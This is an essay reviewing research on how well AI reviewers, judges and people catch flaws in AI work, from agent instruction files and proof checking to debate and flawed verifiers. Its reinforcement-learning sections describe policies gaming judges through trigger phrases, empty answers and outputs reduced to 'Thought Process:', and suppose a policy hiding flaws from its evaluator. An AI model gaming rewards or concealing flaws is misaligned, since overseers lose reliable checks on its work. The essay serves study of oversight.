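A reviewer usually recognises a flaw by comparing the work with something else, such as a test, a source or another part of the same project, but for some flaws there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose an online shop keeps an instruction file for its coding agent. The file includes an instruction to run the tests before every change, but not the fact that the tests need a copy of the price database. It also includes a request for readable code, which the agent would write anyway, and a reference to a payment service that the shop dropped last year. The longest section is about speeding up the checkout page, although customers are leaving because of the delivery charges.

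The file has an omission, a pointless rule, an outdated statement and a solution to the wrong problem. But every line is clear and none contradicts another, so an evaluator could read it many times without reporting any of these flaws.

Reviewers can often find evidence of these flaws once they think to look for it. A search of the code would show that nothing uses the old payment service, and running the tests on a new computer would expose the missing database. The shop could test the line about readable code by having the agent do the same tasks with and without it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites a similar experiment on whole instruction files, which found that the files did not significantly improve agents' success and raised running costs by over 20%. Only the problem with delivery charges requires knowing the customers. Models could often find a logic bug when given a sentence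 stating the broken rule. Omissions are harder to prompt for because every file leaves out almost everything, and only a few of the gaps matter.

### Who reviews agents' instructions

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* examines real files of this kind, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Agents act on them directly, and no compiler or test rejects a bad line, so review is the only check before a change takes effect. The researchers collected 2,870 pull requests that changed these files in 2,246 popular projects.

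In 721 of these, no person or AI reviewer left a real comment. In another 949, reviewers commented only on other files. Only 792, or 28%, received at least one substantive comment about the instructions. The share among all such changes is probably lower, because the collection excluded pull requests without comments from anyone but the author, as well as less popular projects, where review is scarcer. The changes were also hard to review. In 69% of cases, the instructions came with other files, usually code. In 67%, the pull request only added new instructions, so reviewers had no earlier version to compare them with.

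AI reviewers had an advantage in breadth here. Reviewers made a substantive point about the instructions on 40% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI, 27% of those reviewed only by people, and 67% of those reviewed by both. Projects that use AI reviewers may differ in other ways that explain some of this gap.

But a larger share of human reviewers' comments had substance (74%, against 57% for AI reviewers). The human reviewers' empty comments were mostly bare approvals, while the AI reviewers' empty comments tended to summarise the change without judging it.

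### Sixteen kinds of concern

The researchers sorted the comments into 16 kinds of concern without knowing who had written each one. The table shows how often each kind appeared in 2,687 comments by people and 2,042 by AI reviewers. A comment could raise two concerns.

| Concern | What is wrong with the instructions | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Spelling, grammar or layout is poor | 2.8% | 19.0% |
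| Executability | A command, path or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Consistency | They conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Factual accuracy | They state something false about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Staleness | They were right once but no longer are | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Fabrication | They refer to something the project never had | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Conciseness | They are wordy or repeat other text | 2.5% | 1.8% |
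| Specificity | They are too vague to act on | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Completeness | They leave out something the agent needs | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Discoverability | The agent may not load them when it should | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong mechanism | An automatic check should do the job instead | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Security | They permit something unsafe | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Placement | They belong in another file | 3.6% | 0.6% |
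| Audience | They address people instead of the agent | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Triviality | They add nothing useful | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Overreach | They should not exist, even if accurate | 3.9% | 0.2% |

AI reviewers concentrated on problems that a reader can see in the text or check against another file. Human reviewers were far more likely to point out that something was missing or unnecessary. In the video-calling project Jitsi Meet, for example, one of them objected that a passage only listed the project's dependencies.

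The percentages slightly exaggerate the gap on omissions because they include the AI reviewers' many empty summaries. Among substantive comments alone, about a third of people's and 9% of AI reviewers' were about completeness. The AI reviewers still made about 110 comments on missing material, so they can notice omissions. The gap is much wider on necessity, where people made about 255 comments on triviality or overreach and AI reviewers made about a dozen.

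People and AI reviewers both commented on 139 pull requests with AI-written instructions. In 109 of them, a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. This count does not measure how often the AI reviewer raised something the person had missed.

### A test with the whole repository

In ordinary use, AI reviewers may raise fewer concerns than they could, so the researchers ran three of them on 446 of the pull requests, in which people had raised 1,912 concerns that the researchers judged valid. The reviewers were OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each could read the full repository from before and after the change. A concern counted as recovered only if a human judge could quote a passage of the AI review that made the same point.

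| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Executability | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Factual accuracy | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Staleness | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabrication | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Triviality | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overreach | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All 16 kinds | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

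Together the three recovered 132 concerns, or 6.9%. In 347 of the 446 pull requests, they recovered none. Authors had acted on 71% of the missed concerns with a known outcome, compared with 55% of the recovered ones, so the missed concerns were not trivial. Both figures are high partly because the researchers treated an author's response as evidence that a concern was valid.

Sometimes an AI reviewer endorsed the flaw. A person had pointed out that one file mistakenly steered agents away from an "old" directory that had never existed, and OpenCode praised the file for doing so.

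Another case is less clear. A file described Java 21 as the latest version with long-term support, and a human reviewer confirmed this. Codex and Claude Code both said the latest was Java 25, which the study counts as an invention. But Java 25 is a real version with long-term support, released in September 2025. If the human review took place before then, the AI reviewers were applying later knowledge to an older file. Whether a statement is out of date depends on the date assumed, so a test that replays old changes has to specify that date for the reviewer.

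### Are AI reviewers "structurally blind"?

The results in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* support a weaker claim than the paper makes. It concludes that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to the concerns that most need human judgement, and that the task itself, rather than any one model, limits how well they can perform.

The formatting results are the best reason to doubt that poor judgement explains the misses. OpenCode recovered 2.6% of people's formatting concerns and 2.2% of their concerns about placement, audience, triviality and overreach combined. Language models can certainly detect typing errors, and formatting was the most common subject of AI reviewers' comments in ordinary use, so something other than poor judgement must explain many of the misses. OpenCode also recovered 5 of the 98 overreach concerns (5.1%), slightly above its overall rate of 3.9%, although recognising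 overreach takes as much judgement as anything in the list.

The reviewers' instructions are a likely explanation. Each product ran its standard review of the whole pull request, and nobody told it to focus on the instruction file. A standard code review looks mainly for bugs, and OpenAI designed its reviewer to withhold comments that are unlikely to be worth the author's time. About a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters and dismissed the change in a sentence. The researchers attribute the ranking of the three products to effort rather than ability. They also found that a reviewer sometimes loaded the file as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess.

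The results also don't establish a ceiling on how many concerns the products could recover. Each product reviewed each pull request only once, and all three recovered the same concern in just three cases. If their finds had been independent, the three would together have recovered about 8% of the concerns, close to the actual 6.9%. With a ceiling at this level, they should have kept finding the same few concerns. More passes would probably have found more, though perhaps not many more.

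The test also gave no credit for valid points that people had not raised, so it cannot show whether the AI reviews were useful. No second person took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the AI's. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the problems that another had raised, so 100% is the wrong standard. Even so, 3.9% is very low. AI reviewers did as well as a second person on the journal papers, and the tools tested by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues reproduced 20% to 32% of the human concerns on ordinary code.

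Some of the missing knowledge was probably outside the repository. A developer making a change to an NVIDIA project had decided to support only Python 3.12 and to ignore graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both points. A newcomer to the team might have done the same. The researchers had also blocked web access and trimmed the project history so that the reviewers could not look up the answers, but this may have removed evidence that a rule was out of date.

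Lack of knowledge does not explain every flaw the AI reviewers missed. In the PrivateBin project, a person noticed that the instructions mentioned a directory the repository did not contain. Checking this takes only a list of files, yet the three AI reviewers recovered none of the 38 concerns about fabricated content. A simple program that looked up every file and directory named in the instructions could have caught some of them, so the reviewers' failure is partly a lack of breadth.

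The study's central phrase is stronger than its conclusion, which leaves open whether the gap is a fundamental limitation or exists because developers have neglected the task in training.

### Separating missing information from missing judgement

A better experiment would vary the information and the instructions separately. For each concern in a sample, a project maintainer would write down the facts needed to see the problem, without mentioning the problem. In the shop's case, one fact might be "we changed payment providers in March". The maintainer would add several true but irrelevant facts so that the list did not reveal which line was wrong.

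Each AI reviewer would then examine the file in four ways:

| | No extra facts | With the maintainer's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | Measures what the product does now | Measures the effect of information |
| Told to check for all 16 concerns | Measures the effect of instructions | Shows what remains after both |

A large gain from the list of concerns would mean that the reviewer could see the problems but had not looked for them or had not thought them worth reporting. A large gain from the facts would suggest that it had lacked information. If the reviewer had both and still missed a problem that experienced developers from outside the project could find with the same material, it probably lacked judgement. If those developers missed the problem too, the maintainer's list may have left out something that insiders take for granted.

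As in the isolation test for security flaws, the reviewers would also need to see corrected versions of the files to reveal false alarms. Finally, the experimenter could show the model the faulty line with one valid concern and several plausible but invalid ones. If the model picks the valid concern but never raises it unprompted, it can judge the concern and fails only to come up with it.

Anthropic's trials with logic bugs used a design close to this one, and most of the model's failures in code review came from missing information. But a rule is a stronger hint than a background fact because it specifies what the code should do.

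An AI reviewer could also ask for the facts. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* suggests that it first search the project's history and discussions, then ask the maintainer structured questions about whatever it cannot settle. AI reviewers on GitHub now seldom ask authors what they were trying to do.

### Judging research proposals

In research, even insiders may disagree about what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

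Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues analysed why the pairs disagreed. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. An exhaustive reader could avoid the misreadings, but it would still need a way to settle the other disagreements.

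The final test includes only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident in their preference after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate is indirect because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

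The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and none of the others was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time.

Fable 5 seems to have some skill at choosing between proposals that answer different questions, but to be weak when both answer the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 different-question pairs, which is unlikely to be luck. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice on 79% of such pairs in the larger pool from which the test came. Fable 5's overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs.

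The scoring guide asked researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models received the same guide, yet their explanations indicate that the question drove 42% of their predictions on same-question pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though eighteen pairs are too few to measure this effect precisely. The models seem to have relied on the question, the only written standard they had, despite the instruction not to focus on it.

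Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The low scores may partly reflect a lack of effort. A reader's comment on *TASTE* notes that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and the models reasoned briefly and could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason longer, but most models showed no consistent gain.

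The test also measures agreement with the researchers, not whether they were right. One model wrote all the proposals, ten people judged them, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposal led to better results. A model with better foresight than the researchers would have lost marks when it disagreed with them.

### Work that an employer would accept

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a more practical standard. It gives models tasks its own employees do and grades the results as it would grade an employee's work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

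*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on those that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Fable 5.1 also produced a chart too cluttered to make its point, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

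GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs never reached an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Almost any fact check would have missed this mistake, because the percentage was correct and the runs had failed. To see the flaw, a reviewer had to ask why they failed and recognise that the output limit was the cause.

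Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in the November round. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model can do work like this.

These tasks come from one organisation and mostly test how well models produce work, not how well they review it. The first-round average of 65% may also understate what models can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually get it right on the first try.

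Epoch's staff had to turn their expectations into a list of requirements to grade the work. A weaker evaluator could apply parts of such a list to every later report. For example, it could check whether failed runs had hit an output limit before anyone interprets them, but someone first had to recognise that kind of mistake without a list.

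## When the model being judged is stronger than the judge

A list of known mistakes becomes less useful as models improve, because a better model makes fewer of them and its remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise. An evaluator's detection rate can therefore fall even though the evaluator has not changed.

### Fifteen authors and fifteen judges

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect with 15 language models, each used as both author and judge. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). All had known answers, which the judges did not see.

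Each answering model attempted every problem 64 times. For each problem, the researchers picked eight of the model's answers, four right and four wrong where possible, and asked each judge to reason about them and decide whether they were correct. To compare answering models fairly, they measured how well judges rejected wrong answers using only the problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once.

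In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subject areas, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. The judges did better on right answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them, and the share approached 100% for answers by the strongest models.

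Stronger models make different kinds of errors. Suppose a problem asks how many integers have a square below 10. The answer is seven, from −3 to 3. A weak model might list all seven and then write that there are six, a contradiction the judge can see from the text alone. A stronger model might forget the negative numbers, list 0, 1, 2 and 3, and correctly count four. Every line follows from the one before, so the judge has to notice what is missing. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors such as self-contradictions, and it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

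Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which works only if they can solve it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on errors in automatic checking, reports that the judges in this experiment wrongly rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. A judge may also make the same mistake as the author and accept the wrong answer. Shared mistakes could explain part of the 17%, since both models in that pairing belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, but judges from other families also did worse on stronger authors.

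A stronger judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems. (Accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%.) On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. On easy problems, it rose sharply once the judge could solve about 90% of them itself.

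Zhou and colleagues also used judges to filter out wrong answers. On moderately easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the lead of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model over a 9-billion-parameter one from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. When the model writing the answers was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, replacing a small judge with GPT-4o made little difference, and neither judge raised the share of right answers by more than about ten points. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a judge that could solve the hard problems might do better.

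### Fewer errors and more false alarms

As the model being judged improves, its wrong answers become rarer and harder to detect, and both changes affect the judge's precision. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. The table uses Qwen2.5-72B's two detection rates, and all other figures are invented.

| Author's accuracy | Judge's detection rate | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
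|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 204 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 85% |
| 95% | 68% | 34 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 42% |
| 95% | 17% | 8.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 15% |

The fall from 85% to 42% happens only because there are fewer errors to find. The fall from 42% to 15% happens because the judge misses more of them. Filtering also achieves less. If a team discards every rejected answer, 1.7% of the remaining answers are wrong in the second case and 4.4% in the third, compared with 5% without a judge.

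The third row may overstate false alarms, since judges accept a larger share of right answers when the model being judged is strong. If the judge rejected only 1% of those right answers, the share of its rejections that are justified would recover to 47%, but it would still miss 83% of the wrong answers.

### Checking compared with solving

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Hard2Verify*, which tests whether models can check difficult proofs. They took 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake. Under these rules, 58% of the steps passed.

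Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model that wrote the solution.

That comparison sets a low bar. Suppose a model writes ten steps and seven are right. If it then accepts all ten without reading them, its grades are correct for seven steps, so it already scores the same 70% as a checker that it scored as an author. In general,

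share graded correctly − share written correctly = (wrong steps rejected − right steps rejected) ÷ all steps

The result therefore means that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones, but they could still have missed most of the mistakes.

The figures for individual judges show that a judge weaker than the author can catch many errors, but some weak judges are far better at it than others. Qwen2.5-72B, whose detection rate fell to 17% in the earlier experiment, was also among the 29 judges here. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 97% of the right steps and rejected only about 15% of the wrong ones. The weakest judges accepted almost everything. But GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model much weaker than GPT-5, rejected about 57% of the wrong steps while accepting about 93% of the right ones.

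Longer reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20b considerably, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings did not, perhaps because quick readings tend to miss the same mistakes. Pandit and colleagues did not test the alternative of pooling every flaw found in any reading.

The two studies do not contradict each other. Comparing a model's skill as a checker with its own skill as an author does not show what happens when the author improves and the checker stays the same. Pandit and colleagues also saw the effect that Zhou and colleagues describe. All three models that graded one another's work caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, more easily than errors by the other two.

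More recent models also check better than they solve. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports this for every model tested as a critic, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its comparison sets the same low bar. The evidence that newer judges struggle with work by stronger models is less direct. OpenAI's code reviewer from late 2025 had lower recall on code written by Codex, and Gupta and Joshi still cite the fall from 68% to 17% in their October 2026 review. Current judges probably also do worse when the model being judged is stronger, but those exact rates come from a judge that is now old.

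### How much expert labelling a judge can save

A weak judge is also of limited use for measuring how good a new policy is overall. Experts can grade a random sample of the policy's answers, but their time is expensive, so researchers would like a judge to grade most of the answers.

Using the judge's grades alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions both got right and the 15 both got wrong. B scores only 90, although it is the better model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking always reverses on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions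 the judge gets right. They also found that the ranking of ten leading models on a general-knowledge test changed a great deal when a judge with 79% accuracy supplied the answers.

A small set of expert grades can correct the judge's bias. For example, suppose the judge accepts 90% of 100,000 answers. Experts grade another 500 and find that 94% are right, while the judge accepts 91% of the same 500. The judge's figure was three points too low on those 500, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 is 93%.

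The corrected estimate is right on average, but its margin of error depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts' from one answer to the next. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two, the best possible correction makes each expert grade worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) grades

With a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, for example, each expert grade is worth up to 1.33 grades used without the judge, so 750 can replace 1,000. Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model being judged is right. So the judge can at most halve the number of expert grades needed, however many answers it grades.

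A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still help very little. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, but its verdicts contain no information. Another judge with 90% agreement might reject all 100 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000, along with 100 right ones. Its verdicts are much more informative, but *ρ*² is still only 0.44, so each expert grade is worth 1.8 grades without the judge.

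Most judges fall well short of the limit. In the example where the author is right 95% of the time, a judge with a detection rate of 68% would cut the number of expert grades needed from 1,000 to about 750. With a detection rate of 17%, the team would still need about 987.

The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, the experts grade a random sample, and the estimate is right on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the policy is right. For the standard method of correction, Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that give probabilities. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from 2 to 2/*ε*, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three quarters of the grades.

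In experiments with models from 2024 or earlier, using a judge almost always reduced the amount of expert grading needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less. The clear exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Choosing more carefully which answers experts grade can help a little. A larger reduction requires a specialised evaluator or a task that is much easier to judge than to do.

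The theorem limits how well a weak judge can measure a policy, which is a different task from finding flaws. The judge that rejected 200 answers, half of them wrong, can reduce the expert grading needed to measure the policy by less than half. But it is excellent for finding flaws, because someone who checks only the 200 rejected answers will find every error in the batch.

### When a critic's objection helps

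Giving a weak judge a specific objection to check can make its task easier. In debate, the objection comes from another copy of the strong model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests this idea on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

A strong model writes an answer. In one condition, it then defends that answer to a weaker judge. In the other, a second copy of the strong model also reads the answer, decides whether it agrees and explains why. The judge sees the problem and the full answer in both conditions, unlike in the early debate experiments with short stories. Experiments in 2024 had found that debate helped little or not at all when the judge could already see all the material.

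The table shows the critic's effect on a score out of 100 that weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was correct.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Effect of critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
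| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | GPT-OSS-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed.

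One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching network) with *n* points and a given total size for all its branches. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the author's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic supplied the correct minimum and a case where the program would fail, with three points and a total of three. The judge then only had to check this counterexample, not find one itself. It worked out that the minimum for three points is five and rejected the program.

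According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objection. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. In a case involving GPT-OSS, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case for zero that did not exist in the code.

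Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results cannot show how much each one matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. The size of the gain also depends on the comparison, and for the larger Qwen pair it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. A judge given only the author's defence may do worse than one given no argument, so some of the critic's benefit may come from counteracting that defence.

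Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single objection from a strong critic therefore provides most of the benefit, but a weak judge still depends on a strong model to find the flaw.

### People who trust the model

Like the weaker judges in the debate experiments, people often fail to test what a capable model tells them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied 106 freelancers who answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI help. Half of the freelancers also received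 a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so weeks of research did not make them more accurate than accepting every answer would have. On average, their confidence in the model's wrong answers rose after they researched them, though less than their confidence in its right answers did. Many took the lack of contrary evidence they found as support for the answer. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was correct.

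The list probably did not help because many of its suggestions were poor. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Earlier experiments had found that people working with a model could outperform either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed one of these experiments and suggest that much of the gain on factual questions came from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 60%. With a model that is right 75% of the time, this strategy scores 80% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), better than either alone. But the person catches errors only on questions they could already answer. If the model is right 99% of the time, the pair scores 99.2%, and the person still catches only about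 a fifth of the model's errors.

These participants had no expertise in the subjects. The specialists in *DeepFact* usually resisted an AI agent's wrong verdict if they had already reached the right one themselves, but not otherwise. A person who reviews an AI evaluator's findings may need either to know the subject well enough to disagree or to form an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict.

### What happens when the policy trains on the verdicts

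In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts become the policy's reward. In a common method, the policy writes several answers to the same problem and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average for that problem.

Training of this kind can lower an evaluator's detection rate even if the policy never learns to fool it. Suppose a policy's work contains 60 flaws of a kind that the evaluator catches 90% of the time and 40 of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. The evaluator catches 58 of the 100. If training removes nine tenths of the first kind and none of the second, 46 flaws remain and the evaluator catches about nine, or 20%. The policy has improved and the evaluator is no worse, but it now misses most of the flaws it examines. (These figures are invented.)

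Errors by the checker also affect what the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker rejects a share *r* of right answers and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones, right answers earn an average reward of 1 − *r* and wrong answers earn *a*. The difference between them is the useful signal:

signal = 1 − *r* − *a*

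A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones gives a signal of 0.63, the difference between the two rates. If a stronger policy causes the judge to accept 83% of wrong answers, the signal falls to 0.12, and learning slows to about a fifth of its earlier speed. If the signal reaches zero, the policy learns nothing useful, and if it falls below zero, training makes the policy worse.

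Policies can tolerate a surprising number of random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Other models are more fragile, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

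Wrong approvals do much more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. Suppose a judge approves any answer that opens with a certain phrase. If the policy uses the phrase in a few answers, those answers receive higher rewards than the average for their problem, so training makes the phrase more common. The judge's error rate then rises because the policy produces more of the answers it wrongly approves. Testing the judge on the policy's early answers would have revealed few of these errors.

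Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded the word "python", and the model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. The model did not come to rely on a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over an honest answer. Similar failures occur without a planted trigger. When one language model was the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

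Checking every answer does not prevent this, because a checker that applies the same faulty rule everywhere rewards the trick wherever the policy uses it. But some tricks are easy to spot from outside the training loop. A person who read a few of the empty answers would see the problem, even without knowing any mathematics. A policy that deliberately concealed its flaws would probably be harder to check, since it could favour the kinds of flaws that its evaluator tends to miss.

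### A sound checker that looks useless

Training can also make a good checker appear to have stopped working. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* how this happens when a checker tests only one of the requirements an answer must meet.

Cieślak and Łubiński used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. An answer succeeded only if its final result was correct and in a box. A small model checked only the box. They measured how often it scored a successful answer higher than a failed one. This measure, the AUC, is 1 for perfect scoring and 0.5 for chance.

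Before training, the policy often forgot the box, so most failures were ones that the format checker could recognise. After training, it used the box 98% of the time, and nearly all the remaining failures were boxed answers with the wrong number. The format checker has no way to recognise those and is not supposed to. If *q* is the share of failures that already meet the checker's own requirement, then

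AUC = (1 − *q*) × *A*(own) + *q* × *A*(other)

*A*(own) measures how well the checker separates successes from the kind of failure it checks for, in this case missing boxes. *A*(other) measures how well it separates successes from all other failures, and should be about 0.5 for a checker that looks only at the format.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully successful answers | 30.2% | 64.7% |
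| *q* | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| *A*(own) | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| *A*(other) | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Measured AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |

For the trained policy, the formula gives 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489, or about 0.51, in line with the measured value. The checker was still almost perfect at judging format, but almost all the failures in the test were now of other kinds. Even a flawless format checker would score only about 0.52.

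The same test can give a higher score to a worse checker. In an engineering task where 97% of failures already met the requirement being checked, a flawless checker scored 0.515 and an imperfect one scored 0.532. The imperfect checker's scores contained a little information about the other requirement, which raised its result more than its mistakes on its own requirement lowered it.

A team that believes the low score may retrain the checker and damage it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on AI-written designs for software that analyses heart recordings. The checker had to recognise designs that were invalid or exceeded a device's time and memory limits. It separated acceptable from unacceptable designs perfectly (AUC 1.000) when the designs came from the untrained policy. After the researchers retrained it on the trained policy's designs, labelled by overall success, its AUC on the original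 designs fell to about 0.9 for one type of checker and between 0.52 and 0.57 for another. When the retrained checkers helped select designs, more of the selected designs broke the limits.

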